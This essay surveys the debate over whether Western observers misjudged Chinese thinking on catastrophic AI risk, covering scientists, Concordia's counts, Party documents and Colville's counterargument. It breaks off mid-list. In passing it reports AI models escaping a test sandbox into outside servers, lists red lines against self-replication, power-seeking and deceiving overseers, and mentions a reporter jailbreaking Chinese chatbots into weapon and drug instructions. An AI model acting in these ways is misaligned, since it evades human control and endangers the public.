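# Have Western observers misread Chinese thinking on catastrophic AI risk?

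## What the West is said to have got wrong

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm, through misuse, such as helping people build biological weapons, or by escaping human control. Some leading Western scientists have warned about it for many years. Since 2023, researchers who study Chinese technology policy have argued over how far scientists and officials in China share this worry, and whether Western observers misjudged them. China is the main competitor of the United States in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), so the answer affects what Americans think they can do about the risk without falling behind.

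In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot either. The argument depends on the claim that China will not slow down, and Thompson found that people in the AI industry often preface that claim by admitting that they are not China experts.

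By April 2024, someone replying to DMMF in *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* had called the argument one of the most common objections to slowing American research. The thread is on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry, and Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) suggested that Beijing's answer might be more interesting than Washington's. On 15 September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would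 give China competitive edge* (2026).

People who predict that the Chinese state will not slow down have different reasons. Some think that Chinese leaders see no danger. Others think that the leaders may see the danger but would race anyway, and a speech by a worried Chinese scientist does not refute this second view. It therefore helps to ask separately what members of the Chinese elite say, what they mean by it, and what the state then does.

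### What Western observers believed

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan wrote that for most of the previous five years it had been "unclear" whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared Western fears of extreme risks. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, so this was the state of knowledge among specialists. They did not know what Chinese officials thought, which is different from being sure that the officials did not care. By his account, someone who said in 2022 that the West did not know would have been right.

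Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that studies and promotes AI safety, described a view that was closer to a mistake. In the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng recalled that some influential figures had argued in 2023 that China "does not care or is unlikely to act" to reduce AI risks. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that American policymakers were still hearing similar claims, that there was little discussion of risk in China and little intention to regulate.

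The latest disputed reading dates from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and some observers concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) looked at the wider Chinese debate and found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible, which they do not consider a rejection of cooperation.

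These reports are weaker evidence of what the West believed than they look. Ng did not name the influential voices, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke blamed American AI companies without quoting one that denied Chinese concern. All of these writers want to correct the belief they report, and they belong to a small circle. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026 that quotes both Ng and Sheehan.

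That history includes first-hand statements, but few of them concern Chinese attitudes to risk. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", which describes Chinese ambition but not Chinese fears. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", complained in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks implied that Beijing would not restrain its own firms. By then Beijing had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. These rules are evidence against his suggestion about regulation in general, but they deal mainly with online content and hardly address catastrophic risk.

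Other Americans drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same rules. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" in 2023 and warned against letting a geopolitical adversary set the rules for everyone. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, complained that foreign commentators tended to either dismiss Chinese regulations as meaningless or use them as a political prop.

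Some of the people most worried about AI, by contrast, tended to think China was too cautious or too far behind to matter. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, collects their predictions, including one from Connor Leahy, a campaigner against the race to build AGI, who saw "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied under the post that this was one line from a podcast two years earlier, and that the AGI race had since become real. Thompson reports that experts who used to insist that China was not seriously pursuing AGI have also become less confident. One reason is a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, appears devoted to building it.

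### A low estimate from inside China

One of the bluntest dismissals of Chinese concern came from a Chinese writer. In late April 2023, a LessWrong user writing as Lao Mein (2023) posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* in response to Western readers who had taken a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein called the guideline a public relations statement that nobody in China was talking about, and argued that domestic rules on AI no more imply an appetite for a treaty than domestic rules on nuclear power imply an appetite for nuclear disarmament. Lao Mein also thought papers by Chinese scientists proved little, since researchers learn which words will get them published in the West. A follow-up on 22 May, *AI Safety in China*, guessed that China had 10 to 20 AI safety jobs and said expatriates held most of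 them.

Lao Mein wrote as a Chinese person living in China ("we are not Americans"), had worked only in smaller companies, and had one semester of graduate study. Lao Mein based the post on conversations with colleagues and a look through Chinese forums on AI safety and effective altruism. One commenter objected that it contained almost no evidence readers could check, such as articles from Chinese newspapers. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, thought the country was too large and varied for such a verdict.

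Someone in that position has a good view of young engineers but a poor one of senior government advisers. Lao Mein mockingly asked whether any scientist would approach a friend in the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, to propose a treaty limiting AI. Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University who co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk from AGI, had in fact led a Politburo study session on AI. But that session was in 2018, before the paper, and nothing suggests that Gao raised the danger there.

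But ignorance of Chinese cannot explain every low estimate of concern, because Lao Mein needed no translations and still judged concern to be slight. (A commenter on the follow-up did blame language, but said the problem was that Western arguments about AI risk had hardly reached Chinese readers.) Lao Mein described colleagues as interested in the subject and not hostile to it. They said they might switch jobs if someone paid well for it, and went back to work. Within weeks of Lao Mein's April estimate, as another commenter pointed out, prominent Chinese figures signed a one-sentence international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so even if the estimate was fair when made, it may have been out of date by the summer.

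### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party adopted a decision on economic and social policy at its Third Plenum, held once every five years. The decision includes the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish artificial intelligence *anquan* supervision and regulation system". The Party's official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, wrote of an "AI security oversight system".

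An English reader of the official version will probably think of accidents and of loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. "Security" brings to mind hackers, foreign spies or, in a Chinese setting, forbidden political content. The Chinese grammar allows either reading. We also cannot infer a translator's side in the dispute from the English word they choose, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke believe that China is taking meaningful steps on AI risk but still chose "security".

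Context sometimes shows whether "safety" or "security" is meant. Sheehan noted that the clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and inferred that the Party had large-scale dangers in mind, though he was unsure exactly which ones. But senior leaders had also spoken for years of keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which Sheehan took to be about national security and sovereign control over the technology. Where the context doesn't settle the meaning, "safety/security" is the more honest translation.

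### How much weight a Chinese text carries

A statement about AI risk may come from one professor or from the Party's highest leadership, and English-language accounts can report both as what "China says". The main kinds of text differ in whom they commit to a position.

| Kind of text | Example | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist's paper | Gao and co-authors on AGI, 2021 | Its authors |
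| Soft law (official guidance without legal penalty) | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee, September 2021 | Nobody in law; it signals thinking in one ministry |
| Binding regulation | Rules on recommendation algorithms, December 2021 | Companies |
| State Council plan | National AI development plan, 2017 | Ministries and local governments |
| Central Committee decision | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | The whole Party and state, which must then work out the details |

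A paper can be informative even if it isn't binding. According to Sheehan, Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while company executives have a weaker one. Gao and his co-authors wrote that if an AGI began to improve itself without limit, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic" unless people took countermeasures. Not every such remark deserves the same attention. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that follows the comments of three researchers over several years, concludes that their views are broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy in the details.

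The leadership can also adopt language that first appeared in a ministry's guidance. The 2021 ethical norms called for AI always to remain under human control. Sheehan treated this call with caution because guidance from a single ministry does not necessarily reflect the leadership's view. In October 2023, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. This gave the call the leadership's backing but no additional legal force.

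Regulations are binding. Rules issued in 2021 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI, and three other agencies require developers of certain algorithms to register them and complete an *anquan* self-assessment. Central Committee documents influence what regulators do. In December 2020, the Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in an outline on the rule of law, and by the end of November 2022 binding regulations covered both. Plans can steer officials in a similar way. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of commentary on the Five-Year Plan that runs to 2030, interprets a short directive on computing infrastructure as reasserting central authority over where data centres are built.

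The rank of the body that issues a Chinese policy is only a rough guide to the policy's importance. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* ranks the plan above most other rules and standards in importance, but below the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which lower-ranking agencies issued.

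These examples also differ in clarity and authority. Gao's paper is explicit about catastrophe but doesn't commit anyone to anything. The Third Plenum clause has the Central Committee's backing but doesn't specify which danger the oversight should prevent. A reader who combines the paper's content with the plenum's authority attributes to China a position that neither text contains.

### What would count as a misreading

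The charge of misreading holds only if a Western observer had a mistaken belief about Chinese thinking and failed to use evidence against it that was available at the time.

Evidence should count as available only if the observer in question could have read it. In July 2023 Sheehan noted that analysts often translated Chinese policy documents within days of their release, and the ethical norms of 2021 already existed in English. That October Concordia AI reported on the whole field and posted an English summary, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. After that, the language barrier was no excuse for anyone with a professional interest in the question. Missing Chinese-language evidence before then is a far more serious fault in a specialist who reads Chinese than in a senator or a software engineer.

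By this standard, some observers did not misread Chinese thinking. Anyone who said in 2022 that Chinese views were unclear made no error. An observer who saw little concern in early 2023 may have been right at the time, if concern grew afterwards. Johnson's remark of September 2026 is a prediction about what America would lose under a moratorium, so proof that Chinese scientists are worried would not refute it. An unqualified claim, made in 2024 or later, that hardly anyone in China discusses catastrophic risk is much more likely to be a misreading. An optimist who mistook one professor's paper for state policy would also have misread Chinese thinking.

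Analysts who think Western observers got something wrong disagree about what it was. Sheehan and Concordia AI argue that these observers underestimated Chinese concern. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and political language, wrote in July 2025 that more Westerners were coming to believe that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. In his view, they differ fundamentally. Others accept that the concern is real but expect it to have little effect on what Beijing will agree to.

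## The case that Chinese concern was underestimated

By August 2024, Sheehan thought there was "mounting evidence" that China shared Western fears of extreme risks from AI. He said the worry began among leading scientists, who also advise the government, and then reached some official documents. Much of the newer evidence comes from official and Party publications, including a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. This section starts with the scientists, who speak only for themselves, and works up to the Party leadership.

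### What the scientists said

Wen Gao and his co-authors described in 2021 how an AGI might escape human control. A system that can improve itself can use each improvement to make the next one, until it far surpasses human thinking. Western researchers had debated this "intelligence explosion" for years, and Sheehan concedes the argument was not especially novel. He thought the paper mattered because Gao directed a major AI laboratory and sat on several high-level government advisory bodies. But Gao's claim was about what would happen if such a system existed, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility. His paper is therefore poor evidence that he thought the danger urgent.

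Andrew Yao sounded more urgent. He won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, and returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. As a dean at Tsinghua University, he set up a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. He mentioned AI safety in talks from about 2020 and spoke about it more often in 2023. That October he co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in which they warned of the "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author, Lan Xue, chaired the ministry committee that had written China's official ethical norms for AI in 2021.

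In the same month Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), unofficial meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024, and the participants signed a statement with five red lines for AI development:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This would rule out the runaway process in Gao's paper.
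- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence. A system with more resources and access is harder to shut down.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
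- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. Safety tests are of little use on a system that can hide what it can do.

The Chinese signatories included Yao; Ya-Qin Zhang, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; and Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading developer of large models. That May, Sheehan noted, Zhipu also became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges made at a summit in Seoul.

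A signature does not show how a company will behave. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted in November 2026 to make its next model "fully self-training". That need not cross the first red line, because people could still approve each round of training. But it brings Zhipu much closer to the kind of system its chief executive had wanted to keep under tight control.

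The signatories also selected themselves, since scientists who think the danger is remote are unlikely to spend three days drafting a statement about it. The dialogues have continued, with a fifth meeting in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that participants there warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang attended again. Their continued participation suggests that they are serious, but it does not show what the average Chinese researcher thinks.

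Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, has every reason to stress common ground, but in the *Chinese AI* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution he described the Chinese AI community as less focused than the American one on AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion, and more interested in practical applications. Concordia's October 2023 report mentioned a survey suggesting that Chinese AI scholars and the public saw existential risks in AGI but still wanted it developed, though Concordia considered the available surveys outdated and often imprecise.

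Yao's example alone disproves the claim that no senior Chinese scientist worries about catastrophe, but showing that most Chinese researchers share his worry would require much better evidence.

The official press has also published such scientists. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng 2026), a dialogue with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Zeng argued that the usual way of teaching models human values, by having people rate their answers, would probably fail on a superintelligent system. Peng and Zeng wrote that slowing down slightly to lay solid foundations for safety would be better than rushing humanity into a disaster from which it could not recover. In July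 Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). The *People's Daily* interview shows that editors at the Party's main newspaper were willing to print a mild call to slow down, though it does not commit the Party to Zeng's opinion.

### What Concordia counted

Statements by famous scientists are hard to weigh, so Concordia AI also counted laboratories and research papers. Its October 2023 report found at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories working on AI safety. The Spring 2024 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* found that papers on frontier AI safety had risen from an average of 6 a month over seven months to nearly 15 a month over the six months before the report, or roughly 130 papers in all.

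Concordia counted preprints and papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or with AI models for scientific research. It left out safety work on smaller models, military AI, and security topics such as protecting a model from theft. It then looked at the last two or three names on each paper, usually those of the researchers who guided the work. A group counted as "key" if one of its researchers was among those names on at least three papers. Eleven groups met this test, most of them at universities. The number fell from thirteen because Concordia had tightened its criteria. It dropped five groups, merged two and added four.

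The figures are less dramatic than they sound. "Frontier safety" in this count includes watermarking and deepfake detection, which have little to do with catastrophe, as well as attempts to make models follow human values. One of the eleven groups belongs to Microsoft's research arm in Asia. The growth may also partly reflect researchers everywhere moving to large models after ChatGPT, since the count included tests of whether a large model could be fooled but excluded the same tests on small image classifiers.

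The count's main weakness is that it lacks a comparison. Fifteen papers a month could be a large or a tiny share of Chinese AI research, and the number could be growing faster or slower than American output. The count shows that a Chinese research field existed and was growing, but without figures gathered in the same way for other countries, it can't show that China takes catastrophic risk as seriously as they do.

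The papers' subjects are better evidence. In October 2023, Concordia found that Chinese safety tests for language models did not focus on dangerous capabilities. By May 2024, it could cite a Shanghai AI Laboratory test with more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and malware, and a Tianjin University test for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". These are close to the dangers in the IDAIS red lines.

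Concordia promotes international cooperation on AI safety, and its chief executive shared the first report with other participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It has an interest in finding that Chinese and Western concerns are converging. But it also published findings that weaken that case. In 2023 it judged that Chinese companies had been largely passive about frontier risks and that the government was not using its regulatory tools to address those risks. In 2024 it found that industry associations with projects on AI safety were mainly concerned with content and data. An organisation that only wanted to reassure foreigners would probably have left these findings out.

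### What the leadership endorsed

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 set out China's principles for international cooperation, including that AI should remain under human control. Weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, repeated that principle at the British summit. China then joined 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

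Sheehan called both the visit and the signature significant but did not think they settled the matter. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had often complained that others might shut them out of international rule-making. A government unconcerned about catastrophic risk could have signed only to avoid being excluded.

Other leaders soon used similar language. Concordia noted that Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross if humanity is to avoid existential risks. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later listed human control, better interpretability and risk assessment among the requirements for AI safety. These were remarks to journalists and foreign audiences, and they were easy to make.

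TC260, the standards committee guided by the CAC, has written in more detail for a domestic audience. The first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, already listed the risk that AI might one day copy itself, seek external power and try to take control from humans. Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also covered the risk that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 issued version 3.0 in 2026. The framework is not legally binding, but engineers and officials use such documents when they draft technical standards, and the passages on loss of control have no obvious diplomatic purpose.

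In July 2026 Xi returned to the subject in a speech at the World AI Conference. He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for the "endogenous and derivative risks" of AI, according to the translation in *China's Mythos Moment* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Endogenous risks come from the technology itself, and derivative risks come from its use. The general secretary thus backed the idea that AI systems can be dangerous in themselves, though he did not explain how. ChinaTalk concluded that he had put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda.

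### Reading the Third Plenum clause

The clause on AI in the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 is the hardest official text to interpret, and Sheehan treated it as potentially the most consequential. His reading relies on a few Chinese characters, which provide useful but limited evidence.

Sheehan began by retranslating "oversight systems", the phrase used by the Party's own translators. His more direct version was "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a regulator with rules to enforce, while "oversight systems" could mean almost anything, including advice from a committee. Both versions use "safety" without identifying the danger.

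Sheehan thought the decision's clause on AI referred to large-scale dangers, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics, because it appears beside food, drugs and biological hazards in a subsection that also covers disaster relief. He was confident that it did not refer to politically sensitive content produced by AI, because the decision deals with that elsewhere.

This is a good argument against the narrowest reading of the clause, and anyone with a copy of the decision can check it. It is weaker evidence that the drafters were worried about losing control of AI. The clause comes directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, and an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would also be a large-scale threat to the public. We can infer from the clause's placement roughly how large a danger the drafters imagined, but not whether they were thinking of an AI system that nobody can shut down.

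Next he read the commentaries that the Party published in the following weeks, which differed. An official explainer issued with the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the frontier risks that worry Western researchers. A later article in the *People's Daily* came much closer to those risks, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and into ways to keep general-purpose large models controllable. The explainer probably better reflects what the drafters meant, since it came out with the decision, but it supports Sheehan's case less than the article does.

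He called the picture "mixed" and wrote that the exact risks and remedies remained unclear. He also wrote that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and quoted a saying popular with policy advisers, that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". He suggested testing his reading by watching whether the government created or strengthened institutions for frontier safety. China launched such an institution, a network called CnAISDA, in February 2025.

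### The *Qiushi* article

The November 2026 *Qiushi* article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"; Qing, 2026) is far more explicit than the plenum clause. Qing Yuan lists deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power networks, and weapons that shorten the time for military decisions. Qing then describes something "more alarming", writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

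According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear so far in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers read the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve machines improving themselves. But whether the term means a burst or an explosion, Qing also writes of AI with unexpected goals and of a danger to human survival, which are not concerns about censorship.

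It is harder to say whose position the article represents. The Party's theory journal is not the Central Committee, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The remedies are also mild compared with the danger. Qing does not propose slowing down, but recommends that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing also blames unilateral export controls, plainly those of the United States, for making joint work on risk assessment difficult.

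Eleven days later the journal's website published a digest, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable global AI governance system"). It kept the remedies, including the demand for human control, but left out the sentence on human survival. The omission probably reflects the digest's scope rather than an editor's second thoughts, since the digest is drawn from the last part of the article, on solutions, and the sentence comes from the first part. The digest also links to the full text.

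The warning was not a complete surprise either. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a restricted test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame for AI that may run out of control?"), a commentary on the *Qiushi* website (Zhong, 2026), used the incident to explain how a system without malice can do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal. The commentary cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control, included the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun, and concluded that more and more people saw the risk as real. Zhong then called the incident proof that American policy paid too little attention to safety.

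Chinese commentators can use warnings about losing control of American AI to criticize the United States, which is a reason for some caution about how sincere those warnings are. But Zhong also asked leading AI companies everywhere to add guardrails, and TC260's framework applies to Chinese developers and does not blame the United States.

### Did China change its mind?

Most of this evidence dates from 2023 or later. Before then, an outside observer could have found Gao's paper, a few remarks by Yao and the 2021 ethical norms. Some leading Chinese experts had voiced worries as early as 2016, according to Concordia's October 2023 report, but they were exceptions. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but neither of China's two main AI conferences yet gave the subject its own session. Sheehan himself wrote that extreme risks remained "on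 the margins" of Chinese research and policy until the end of 2022.

The discussion then grew quickly. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full day of talks on frontier safety, with prominent scientists from China and the West. The first IDAIS meeting, Xi's initiative and the Bletchley signature followed within about five months. Western governments began setting up AI safety institutes that same year, so Chinese officials were hardly late.

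The record therefore fits a change in Chinese views better than a long-standing Western misreading. Sheehan's title refers to this change, and his article mostly describes how Chinese views developed after ChatGPT. A Western specialist who saw little concern in 2021 had missed one notable paper and some soft law, but was right about the general picture. That judgement was much harder to defend by the autumn of 2023, after Yao and Xi had both spoken publicly.

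Official Chinese language kept changing after that too. Sheehan was being careful in August 2024, as was any reader who found the plenum clause too vague to prove anything about loss of control. But that reader would need a new argument after the *Qiushi* article. In September 2026, two months before that article appeared, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. The next day, the same newspaper ran an opinion column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), in which Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue machines.

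## The case that China means something different by AI safety

Alex Colville thinks the newer error is to see the words "AI safety" in a Chinese document and assume its drafters were worried about runaway machines. Writing for the China Media Project in July 2025, he named Sheehan and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who saw too much agreement. Clark had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville welcomed dialogue on catastrophic risk but argued that the Party's first priority in regulating AI is political control.

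### What a Chinese safety test covers

Colville's main evidence is a standard for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025, effective 1 November. It tells developers how to filter and label their training data and how to test their models. A company must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before legally launching it in China, so no commercial developer can ignore these rules.

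Developers must guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Colville accepts that some match international practice. But violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official list of public virtues, come first. These violations include undermining national unity, promoting extremism and endangering national security. Developers must also write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language the service supports, and update it at least once a month.

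Most governments worry about extremism and national security, so Colville turned to sample questions to see how broadly a tester might apply these headings. In the samples, advocating human rights can be classed as a threat to state power, and a public artwork as "terrorism and extremism". A body that helped draft the standard also helped write the samples, but they are a separate product, marketed as a supplement. They show how some insiders understood the rules, though the CAC may enforce them more or less strictly.

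The drafting history also supports Colville's argument. An earlier version of the requirements mentioned long-term dangers, including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard left them out.

Colville then tried three chatbots: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. He asked each, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Qwen3 named some but also praised the government's efforts. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process".

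Colville's trial was very small. He reported asking three models one question and a single model another, and he did not ask a Western chatbot either question for comparison. The answers confirm that Chinese chatbots follow the Party line on Uyghurs and Taiwan, which Sheehan would not dispute. They can't show whether the same companies also test if their models will help users with biological weapons.

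Later in 2025, Colville addressed that question more directly in another article for the China Media Project. In about five minutes, he used a simple trick to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives. He noted that OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before. This is better evidence that Chinese developers had neglected a catastrophic danger while closely controlling political speech. But a company can worry about a danger and still do little about it. DeepSeek had published figures showing that such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable ones, so the company was measuring the problem.

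Sheehan had already replied to Colville in an interview, Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*. He agreed that the Party had mostly used *anquan*, in connection with AI, to mean ideological security and political stability, and he thought that for a while China and the West had been talking about fundamentally different things. But he claimed that a newer use of the term, closer to the Western one, had appeared in the year before the interview. A standard for censoring chatbots is compatible with that claim, because Sheehan never said the older use had disappeared.

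### One pledge, two readings

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. Colville used the same pledge as his perfect example of "imagined convergence". He read its references to safety and security as describing a Party-led programme that puts political security first.

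Singer thinks the Chinese drafters modeled their pledge on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, also signed the Chinese pledge. The table lists the six Chinese commitments beside the closest ones from Seoul.

| Chinese pledge | Seoul commitments | Which reading the clause supports |
|---|---|---|
| Create safety teams and define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and say what happens if a model reaches them | Singer's, in part: both ask for limits, but the Chinese text attaches no consequence to them |
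| Have experts attack models before release, with attention to fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Have experts attack models to find severe and novel threats | Singer's on method; neither on the dangers to test for |
| Protect training and user data; prevent "unauthorized outputs" | Protect unreleased models from theft | Colville's, weakly: the phrase could cover banned speech, but the clause is about data and privacy |
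| Test infrastructure for weaknesses and plan for incidents | Invest in cybersecurity and encourage outsiders to report flaws | Singer's, on ordinary computer security |
| Disclose what a model can do, its limits and its risks | Disclose capabilities and limits | Singer's |
| Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Study the risks of frontier models | Singer's, weakly: this is the nearest the pledge comes to loss of control |

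The largest difference is in the first row. According to the UK government, the Seoul companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. The Chinese pledge contains no such promise. Singer noticed the omission and offered an economic explanation, that Beijing wanted to signal its support for AI and that red lines might have looked like over-regulation.

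The pledge doesn't mention socialist values, national unity or any other political subject, so Colville has to rely on circumstantial evidence. The CAC's standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, and ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to it. They probably had its tests in mind when they promised to test their models. But the pledge came from an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), while the standard came from the CAC, and a company that has to satisfy both bodies need not think they want the same thing.

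Singer's reading also has a gap, because the pledge names no catastrophe, such as biological weapons or an AI that resists being shut down. That makes it poor evidence of shared fears, though it is good evidence of shared methods. Singer has since put the case more cautiously. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) still found that the pledge closely mirrored the Seoul commitments, but judged frontier safety a secondary priority in China, behind AI development and economic growth.

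### Control against speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans debate safety against speed, asking what a model might do and how much testing it needs before release. The main tension in China, Lee argues, is between control and speed. In Lee's account, the Party wants AI to spread quickly through the economy but fears that it will weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order.

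Lee assigns the main institutions to the two sides. The Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence, and the CAC favour control. MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planners, favour speed and must raise the use of AI agents and similar products above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee admits the division is untidy, since MIIT helped issue the rules on labelling AI content and the CAC supervises the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework. A smaller group of scientists and officials works on frontier risks, but in Lee's judgement it has far less authority than either side.

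Sheehan can accept most of this. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) had already described control and growth as the competing aims of Chinese AI policy since 2017.

Lee's clearest evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published in a CAC magazine on 13 September 2026. Chen's essay lists six kinds of risk:

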